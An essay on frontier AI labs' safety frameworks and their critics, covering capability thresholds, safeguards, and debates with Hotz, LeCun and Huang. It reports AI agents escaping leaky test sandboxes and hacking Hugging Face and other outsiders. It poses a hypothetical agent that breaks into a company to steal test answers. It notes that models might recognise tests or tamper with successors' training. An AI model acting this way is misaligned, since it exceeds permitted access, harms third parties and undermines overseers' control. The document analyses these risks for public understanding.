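# Criticism of Frontier AI Labs' Safety Protocols

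## What the labs' safety protocols are

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have written their own rules for testing new models, containing them during development, and deciding when to release them or hold them back. These rules and practices, some public and some internal, are a lab's safety protocols. The main public one is the safety framework, in which a lab states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger.

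OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risk, which the company describes as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Most everyday complaints about chatbots fall under other policies.

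### From training to release

Under OpenAI's framework, a new model more capable than any the lab has released first goes through automated tests for dangerous capabilities. Each test is a proxy for something the lab cannot measure directly. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure.

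To find out the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, run it at its strongest settings, and give it the best available scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts, a study in a biology laboratory, or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm).

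The lab then compares the model with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its protections. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human, given the right equipment.

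OpenAI combines test scores with what it calls holistic judgment, so no score is decisive on its own. Its 2026 assessment of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, is an example. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. After OpenAI had gathered more evidence for three and a half weeks, its *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold: given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown software flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing every stage. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

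Once a model crosses a threshold, the lab has to add safeguards. To guard against malicious users, the lab can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or give access only to people it trusts. Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers in real time. Other safeguards address misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or using means that its developers did not intend. The lab might restrict what the model can access and have humans and other AI systems monitor it. A lab must also protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the lab's filters. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further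 development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The model then needs approval. At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones, though it aims to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

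The public learns about the labs' safety protocols mainly from system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests and their results. In a risk report, which is broader, the lab assesses how much danger its current models pose with safeguards in place and gives its evidence. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment through numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

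In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI wants something similar before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as in those industries will be hard.

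Finally, the lab releases the model. In a general release, anyone can sign up to use it. In a restricted release, the lab gives it only to selected users because it judges a wider release too risky. A lab can also delay release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

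A lab's own staff start using a model before the public does, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments without access to real outside systems. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. It has to guard against large-scale misuse only once the model is deployed externally.

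Safety researchers worry about the middle stage because of the work models do there. Anthropic expects misalignment risk to arise first in systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, since such a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The company has a review process before internal deployment, but outsiders may learn of a risky internal model late. If Anthropic finds that one poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has analysed publicly, it gives itself 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis.

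### The main frameworks compared

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. The first two cover models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and models that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to make new kinds. The third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI put Astra in its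 top category because of that danger.

OpenAI now has two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California and the European Union. Its threshold is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and its list of risks is longer. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it thought persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. The newer document covers it as "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

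For the other three labs, the fullest comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Meta considers how far a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so it gives less weight to a model that only provides what an attacker could get elsewhere. xAI relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmark scores. METR's survey dates from December 2025, so it does not cover any changes these three labs made in 2026.

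| Framework | Risks covered | Who decides and who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports. Outside review is compulsory only in some cases. |
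| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A board committee oversees. Outsiders test when OpenAI sees a need and testers are available. |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | As above. For EU purposes the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees. |
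| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Intends internal and external oversight, according to METR |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Intends internal and external oversight, according to METR |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Malicious use, including cyber and mass-casualty weapons; loss of control | Intends internal and external oversight, according to METR |

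The rules on checking are looser than those on decision-making. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if both the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board, can also demand one. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe.

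In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compares their access to an employee's in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in its pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR.

### How the frameworks spread

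METR first proposed, in 2023, that labs should tie their safety measures to the measured abilities of their models, and Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19 of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, that policy committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, according to its progress report for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI (2025)).

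Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks from AI developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA as well as the five labs above.

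The twelve frameworks have less in common than their shared label implies. All of them commit developers to some protective measures at release, some form of accountability, and updates over time. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight (counting Anthropic's older policy) give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. Without such testing, a finding that a model is below a threshold means little, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. xAI's framework has no commitment to such testing, no conditions for halting development, and no testing schedule.

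Legislators have since drawn on the frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The labs keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of its policy, five of them from 2026, on a page it updated in December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

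### What the critics disagree about

Critics of these protocols often want opposite things, partly because they disagree about whether the danger is real. The thresholds describe catastrophes that a model might make possible, and most of the evidence comes from proxy tests that the labs chose and ran. Critics who find the scenarios far-fetched will think the protocols excessive or suspect a sales pitch, while those who find them plausible will want to know why the tests are not stricter.

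A lab that writes its own safety framework can also revise it and interpret its thresholds, so it is unclear whether the rules bind the lab. Anthropic's account of its first year under its policy lists several lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. That change could be a sensible adjustment or a small example of the problem with letting a lab revise its own rules.

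At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's own executives normally make the final decision on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, even though most of the people who would bear that risk are outside the company. Some critics would give that decision to governments or independent auditors. Others fear that regulation would mainly protect the biggest labs from competition, and would rather leave more of the choice to users.

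## Technologists who say the danger is exaggerated

Some well-known engineers and executives think the labs overestimate the danger of AI. George Hotz, a hacker and company founder, sees nothing new to fear in AI that finds software flaws. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the labs face ordinary engineering problems and should either solve them or close. LeCun and Huang also criticize the labs for careless testing, in terms that people far more worried about AI would endorse.

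### Hotz: software flaws are easy to find

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected partners. According to Telecomlive's *Why Anthropic and everyone else 'scared' of the company's latest AI model*, George Hotz, who was the first person to unlock an iPhone and now runs the self-driving start-up comma.ai, responded on social media that he could find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) more cheaply and quickly than Mythos. He said that only the restrictions on bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, stopped him. He wrote that zero-days "are not that hard to find in most software" and offered to release one a day until a major new model came out.

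Hotz argues that most software contains many undiscovered flaws, which a skilled person can find without great expense. In his view, few people look because hacking without permission is illegal and the legal work is poorly paid, so the scarcity of zero-days doesn't show that they are hard to find. *AI Zero-Day Discovery* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Make hacking legal." He concludes that a model that finds zero-days has done nothing remarkable, and that OpenAI and Anthropic should "shut up" about cybersecurity risk.

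The premises are fairly plausible. Ahmed, a developer who also does security reviews, writes that time, scope and legal cover limit his work more than his ability to find bugs does. In a typical two-week review, he finds more bugs than the client can fix in two months. Anthropic's model worked without those limits. But Ahmed also points out that Apple pays $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. If such flaws were easy to find, hackers would flood Apple with them and the price would fall. Hotz was talking about "most software", though, and an iPhone is an unusually hard target. Hotz had not begun his daily releases when Ahmed wrote on April 19, but either the legal risk or the difficulty of finding flaws could explain that.

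Hotz's conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. People look for flaws when the reward they expect outweighs the effort and the risk of punishment. Hotz's argument covers the reward and the punishment, but a model reduces the effort. That makes little difference to Hotz, who can already find flaws easily, but a great deal to someone who could never have found them alone.

Hotz's own view of criminals further weakens his argument. A security researcher who blogs as xm4ch1n3 (2026) quotes him as saying that criminals usually aren't skilled. If so, their lack of skill is one of the main protections for flawed software, and a capable model could remove that protection. The more undiscovered flaws there are, the more such a model would find for them. So Hotz's first premise, that flaws are everywhere, is a reason to worry about models that make them easier to find.

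The same researcher objects that Hotz conflates two claims, that software has bugs and that AI makes attackers more powerful. Hotz's evidence concerns the first, but the labs are warning about the second. The researcher also doubts that criminals are mostly unskilled, since attackers range from amateurs to professional ransomware gangs. Skilled attackers gain speed from AI. Human experts tend to skip inputs they expect to fail, but a language model can try them anyway and go through tens of thousands of pieces of complex code in under a day.

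Defenders can also use AI to search for software flaws. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. An email in Marginal Revolution's *Another possible cyberequilibrium?* (2026) suggests that this could make hacking less profitable. Attackers usually want to save a zero-day for the best moment, but defenders may find the flaw before then. The blog's host calls the idea interesting but would not bet on it.

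For that to happen, defenders would have to repair flaws about as fast as models find them. The early signs were poor. Ahmed, citing the security company Vidoc, reports that 99% of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched weeks later. xm4ch1n3 adds that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, had to suspend bounty programmes because AI-written submissions flooded the queue. Finding flaws at this scale also creates a problem that one clever hacker releasing one flaw a day would never cause. The International Monetary Fund, in an analysis that DebateUS reprints, argues that making flaws easier to find makes attackers more likely to hit several widely used systems at once. Banks share much of their software and many of their cloud services, so their systems could fail together.

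A more modest version of Hotz's view is still plausible. *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, by the security firm TrustedSec, argues that phishing, stolen passwords and known but unfixed flaws are a bigger problem for most organisations. An attacker who can get in with a stolen password doesn't need a zero-day. Cheap new zero-days might therefore change less for an ordinary company than the alarm about Mythos suggested, though TrustedSec regards them as an extra problem on top of the old ones.

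Hotz's claim that flaws are easy to find also raises doubts about restricted release. xm4ch1n3 rejects his conclusion and considers the danger real, but thinks one lab can do little about it by keeping Mythos behind an approved list. The security company AISLE had shown that small, cheap models could spot some of the same flaws once someone isolated the relevant code for them.

### LeCun: obedient agents in leaky sandboxes

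LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *Fortune* published the interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, on October 1. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. It is developing an alternative to language models, so it would gain if they proved a dead end.

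Forlini asked LeCun about the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the labs' control. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. LeCun had "zero concerns" about these incidents too. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been in sandboxes, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many labs don't understand cybersecurity.

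These technologists argue that the agents had no aims of their own and escaped because people built the test environments badly. They say competent engineers could have prevented the escapes, and they see the incidents as evidence of poor engineering at the labs, not of AI slipping out of human control.

People who are much more worried than LeCun accept his point about engineering. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher, that same week, named the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason AI may cause "great harm to the world". The two men draw opposite conclusions because LeCun's phrase "totally preventable" describes what a competent lab could do. The risk to the public depends on what the actual labs do, and LeCun has a low opinion of them.

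His claim that the agents did as asked faces an objection from Hinton, his fellow prizewinner. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying of AI systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". Hinton fears that in pursuing those goals, they may derive subgoals that are bad for people. Suppose a lab tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a hacking test, and the agent breaks into a real company to steal the answers. The agent has done what the lab asked, but it is still misaligned because misalignment covers means as well as aims, and nobody wanted it to use those means.

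A better sandbox would have stopped that agent during the test, but it would not have changed how the agent pursues its goals. Companies sell agents to work in real systems, with real email accounts and code, where no sandbox will contain an agent that breaks into things to finish its task. Still, LeCun can fairly say that these incidents do not establish Hinton's worst case, in which an AI wants to get rid of people altogether.

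### LeCun's doubts about language models

LeCun's confidence about extinction depends more on his view of language models. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and LeCun doubts that this gives them enough understanding of the real world. He would rather build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings, including the results of their own actions. A robot with a good world model could handle a task it had never practised. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that AMI Labs is building such models for industry.

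Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* reports that in May 2026 Yann LeCun called AI tools "still not very good at reasoning" and noted that AI researchers have often expected human-level machines too soon. He was more careful in Seoul on October 12, when he said that current AI replays the knowledge humanity has built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also argued that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

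That exception covers a lot of what the labs are worried about. xm4ch1n3 reports that by April a system from the company Axiom had scored 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard university mathematics competition, which is difficult to reconcile with weak reasoning. In software, OpenAI's Astra had already reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two of the three dangers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, are largely matters of software, so a model could cross both thresholds and still know as little about the physical world as LeCun says.

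The third danger is biological and chemical weapons, and even there his description is less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with *known* threats, and a model might be able to give that help by repeating what experts have already written.

LeCun's doubts apply more strongly to scenarios in which AI operates without people. A system that had to run laboratories, repair machines and maintain its own power supply would need the kind of physical understanding that he thinks language models lack. But it might get some of that understanding from people it had hired or deceived, and world models of the kind he is building would supply the rest if they worked. His doubts are a reason to think the most extreme dangers are further off than the labs fear, but not that they can never arrive.

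LeCun made two other points in Seoul that bear on safety protocols. One was that developers can fine-tune a language model, or train it further, to avoid dangerous answers. This is one of the labs' standard safeguards, but people who have the model's weights can undo it, and xm4ch1n3 observes that suitable fine-tuning recipes have been public since 2023. His second point was that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided there are proper safety standards. That condition matters because regulators outside the company have to certify an airliner before it carries passengers, while the labs mostly certify themselves. Taken seriously, the comparison favours stricter protocols, although LeCun made it while arguing against a slowdown.

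Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls superintelligence a fairy tale but sharply criticises how the labs work. He thinks unpredictable models with powerful digital tools are enough to cause great harm. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he recalls comparing an agent with hacking tools to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames "reckless experiments" and says the labs could avoid such harm by following "common-sense research safety protocols". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He also complained that many young people at these companies had never worked anywhere that develops real products with discipline.

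LeCun also wants the warnings to stop because he thinks they do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. If he is right, lab executives have a reason to choose their words with care, but the harm doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

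### Huang: contain the models or close the labs

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the labs the chips they train their models on, and it now owns Hugging Face. He wants AI developed "as fast as we can", a phrase from the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). In an interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, released on September 23, he was more critical of the labs than that phrase suggests.

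Huang thinks of an agent as software that plans and pursues an objective but has no will. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the conversation, reports his joke that there is no willpower here, only electrical power. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thought the Hugging Face hack had exposed two engineering problems. The first was containment, because testers must properly isolate an agent. The second was alignment, which he described as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

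Huang argued that if the labs can contain their models, they should do so and hold back any product until it is safe. If they have no way to contain their experiments, he said, "the answer is that we have ...". He sees no case for relaxing the law either way. Some executives had asked for exemptions from antitrust and product liability law so that they could slow down, and Huang had never come across such a request, according to Dina.

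Dellinger (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*, quotes Huang's comparison with a robotaxi, which engineers don't ship if they don't know how to make it handle a difficult road condition. Klein objected that OpenAI had never shipped the system that caused the trouble, which was still an experiment. Huang replied that the lab should then find the root cause and improve its process, and that this was still engineering.

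Klein's objection is stronger than Huang acknowledged, because deciding not to ship an unsafe model doesn't prevent harm before release. An unsafe robotaxi in a locked garage hurts nobody, but an agent escaped from a test and hacked another company. A model that a lab uses internally before release could also do harm.

No lab is likely to announce that it cannot contain its experiments, and none can promise that it always will. A lab usually believes its sandbox is sound until it fails. It is hard to decide how much evidence of containment a lab needs before it runs an experiment, and who should judge that evidence. Safety frameworks are an attempt to answer these questions.

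Huang supports third-party safety auditors and wants the labs to spend far more on checking their work. By his account, Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip, and said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, which would also increase chip sales. 董 quotes him in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* as saying that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one. Nvidia's ratio may not transfer to AI labs, because chip designers know what each circuit should do, while nobody can write down the correct answer to every request a model might get. But many safety researchers share his underlying complaint that the labs test too little for what they build.

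### Whether a lab can stop alone

Labs told to "just stop" usually cite competition. Klein cited a letter signed by more than 1,300 lab employees, who say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar point in May in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), which describes developers "locked in a competition with one another" because there is no coordinated global slowdown. Huang rejected this argument. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein. "These are CEOs with agency."

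Huang is right if the claim he disputes is that a company is unable to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said much the same a week earlier in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), insisting that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models without waiting for a joint agreement.

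But the employees also worry that stopping alone may achieve little. If two labs are equally close to building a dangerous model and only one halts, it loses customers and staff, and the other builds the model anyway. If both halt, the public is safer and neither falls behind. Each lab might prefer that both stop, but still continue because it cannot count on its rival to stop. Telling each chief executive that they have agency does not solve this problem.

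How much competition between labs matters depends on the harm. A lab that builds a sound sandbox prevents its own agents from escaping, whatever its competitors do. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for accidents like the Hugging Face hack, and Huang's comparison to a carmaker is fair. The comparison fails for dangers that any of several labs could cause, such as a model that helps novices make a weapon. One company's restraint only delays these dangers, perhaps by a few months, unless other labs follow.

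Huang's other option, shutting the labs down, has the same difficulty, because he did not make clear who "we" are. If he expects each lab to close itself, the careful ones will go first and the reckless ones will carry on. If he means governments, they would need the power to close a lab before it has done any harm, and enough information about its experiments to know when to use that power. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, reports that Huang is not opposed to regulation. But his main advice is to use existing law. "We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he says in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).

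He is relying on liability. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does, or whose executives might go to prison, has a strong reason to be careful. Liability works well for moderate harms but badly for a catastrophe on the scale that the safety frameworks describe, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Dellinger jokes that liability to shareholders is an odd reason to avoid destroying the world, since the shareholders would be dead too.

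Huang's argument is weaker when he talks about probabilities. He told Klein that Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction was irresponsible and had no basis in science, and he brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which had turned out badly. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that days earlier Huang had told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. If no science supports 10%, it is hard to see what science would support zero. Hinton's bad forecast about radiologists justifies discounting his number somewhat, but not replacing it with another guess.

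Huang's dilemma doesn't depend on the chance of disaster being zero, however. An engineer who put the chance at 10% could accept it in full, and would probably want it enforced sooner. It is also stricter than the labs' own rules in one respect. OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development only at the Critical threshold, while Huang would close a lab that could not contain its experiments, whatever threshold its models had reached.

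## The charge that safety claims serve the companies' interests

LeCun and Huang mostly accuse the labs of being wrong. Other critics, and sometimes these two, say the labs warn about AI because the warnings benefit them. These critics often conflate three accusations. The first is that talk of danger advertises the product. The second is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by keeping out rivals. The third is collusion, since competing labs that agree to slow down may simply be agreeing not to compete.

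Each accusation needs its own evidence. A lab could believe all of its warnings and still break antitrust law, or it could exaggerate them to impress customers without lobbying for anything.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its model could break into a bank is also telling customers that the model is very capable. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes, then rejects, the reasoning that if an AI could wipe out humanity, it can surely handle a company's paperwork. According to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026), Huang has suggested that the alarm over AI and cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, has also accused the labs of using fear as marketing, though he partly conceded that the cyber risk is real.

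In cybersecurity, the ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to customers, since a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for a paying defender. An honest warning would therefore advertise the product just as well as an invented one, so the fact that warnings attract customers is weak evidence that they are invented. Stronger evidence would be a lab making claims that went beyond what its own tests supported, or outside testers finding much less than the lab had described. If the lab kept issuing warnings when they cost it money, that would count against the accusation.

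Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's vice-president of research. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news article, recounts that OpenAI at first released only a cut-down version because it feared that people would use the full model to flood the internet with fake news. The day after the announcement, *New Scientist* called the fears overblown and judged GPT-2 no more dangerous than kinds of fakery that had existed for years. Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of the models' output out of ten. The version that OpenAI released in August, about half the size of the full model, got 6.72, and the full model got 6.91.

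Those scores suggest that holding back the largest version achieved little once the August version was out. They don't show that GPT-2 was harmless, since people found text from both versions fairly believable. Still, OpenAI's fear of a flood of fake news was a poor reason to keep withholding the largest version after releasing the August one, and the episode is a fair reason to doubt a lab's forecasts of harm.

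The false alarm over GPT-2 is stronger evidence that the labs misjudge danger than that they exaggerate it to sell products. Alexander describes Amodei in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia and always insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. A person like that will raise false alarms without any commercial motive. Sincerity does not make those alarms more useful to the public, however.

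### When a government believed the danger

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the White House had flagged a security vulnerability and that Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The dispute led to export controls that forced the models offline for nearly three weeks.

LeCun called the order self-inflicted, which is partly fair. A company that spends years telling governments its technology is dangerous can't be very surprised when one of them restricts it. But if the warnings helped bring on the order, they were bad advertising, because nobody can buy a model that is offline. LeCun also criticized the order itself. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that he compared it to banning the printing press, and quotes him as saying, "Safety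 yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

The quarrel also gives the critics some support, because Anthropic played down the danger when admitting it would cost money. It later did something similar over the incidents in which its Claude models hacked outsiders during tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

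If a lab sees danger clearly in general but less clearly when it is at fault, its interests affect its warnings, even though the warnings are not pure marketing. Two cases are too few to establish this pattern. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability in June, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks the government was panicking over nothing. An independent account of how serious the flaw was would help more than further speculation about motives.

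### Rules that keep out rivals

Testing for regulatory capture requires comparing who asked for a rule with who would bear its costs. The accusation is stronger if the rule would cost smaller rivals more than it would cost the lab proposing it, or if the lab resists the parts that would bind the lab itself. It is weaker if the lab backs rules that would cost it a lot, or if the rules exempt small companies.

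Most of the argument concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading commercial models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the company controls. These companies lose a customer whenever a business switches to a free model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics including Sacks replied that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, because it would make it harder for competitors to release models and so entrench the largest companies.

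LeCun went further on November 22, writing on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, in order to stay in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, in which Amodei said that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user who abuses it, but that once it releases the model in an uncontrolled manner, the matter is "entirely out of your hands".

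That testimony is an argument for treating open models as riskier, but it doesn't call for outlawing them, so LeCun has to infer the plan. His inference also fits badly with his other remarks. In October he had called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. In the November thread he called the effective altruism movement, which he thinks "basically owns" Anthropic, a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Members of a messianic cult are usually sincere. If Amodei is deluded, he may also want control, but he isn't inventing the danger to get it.

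### The open-weights letter

The dispute over open models had escalated in July, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the open-weight model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese labs. On July 24, 25 companies and groups published a letter urging Washington not to crack down. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the signatories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, did not sign.

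OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic never did. Masnick says OpenAI and Google reconsidered because their absence had become the story. PPC Land puts the number of signatory organisations at 77.

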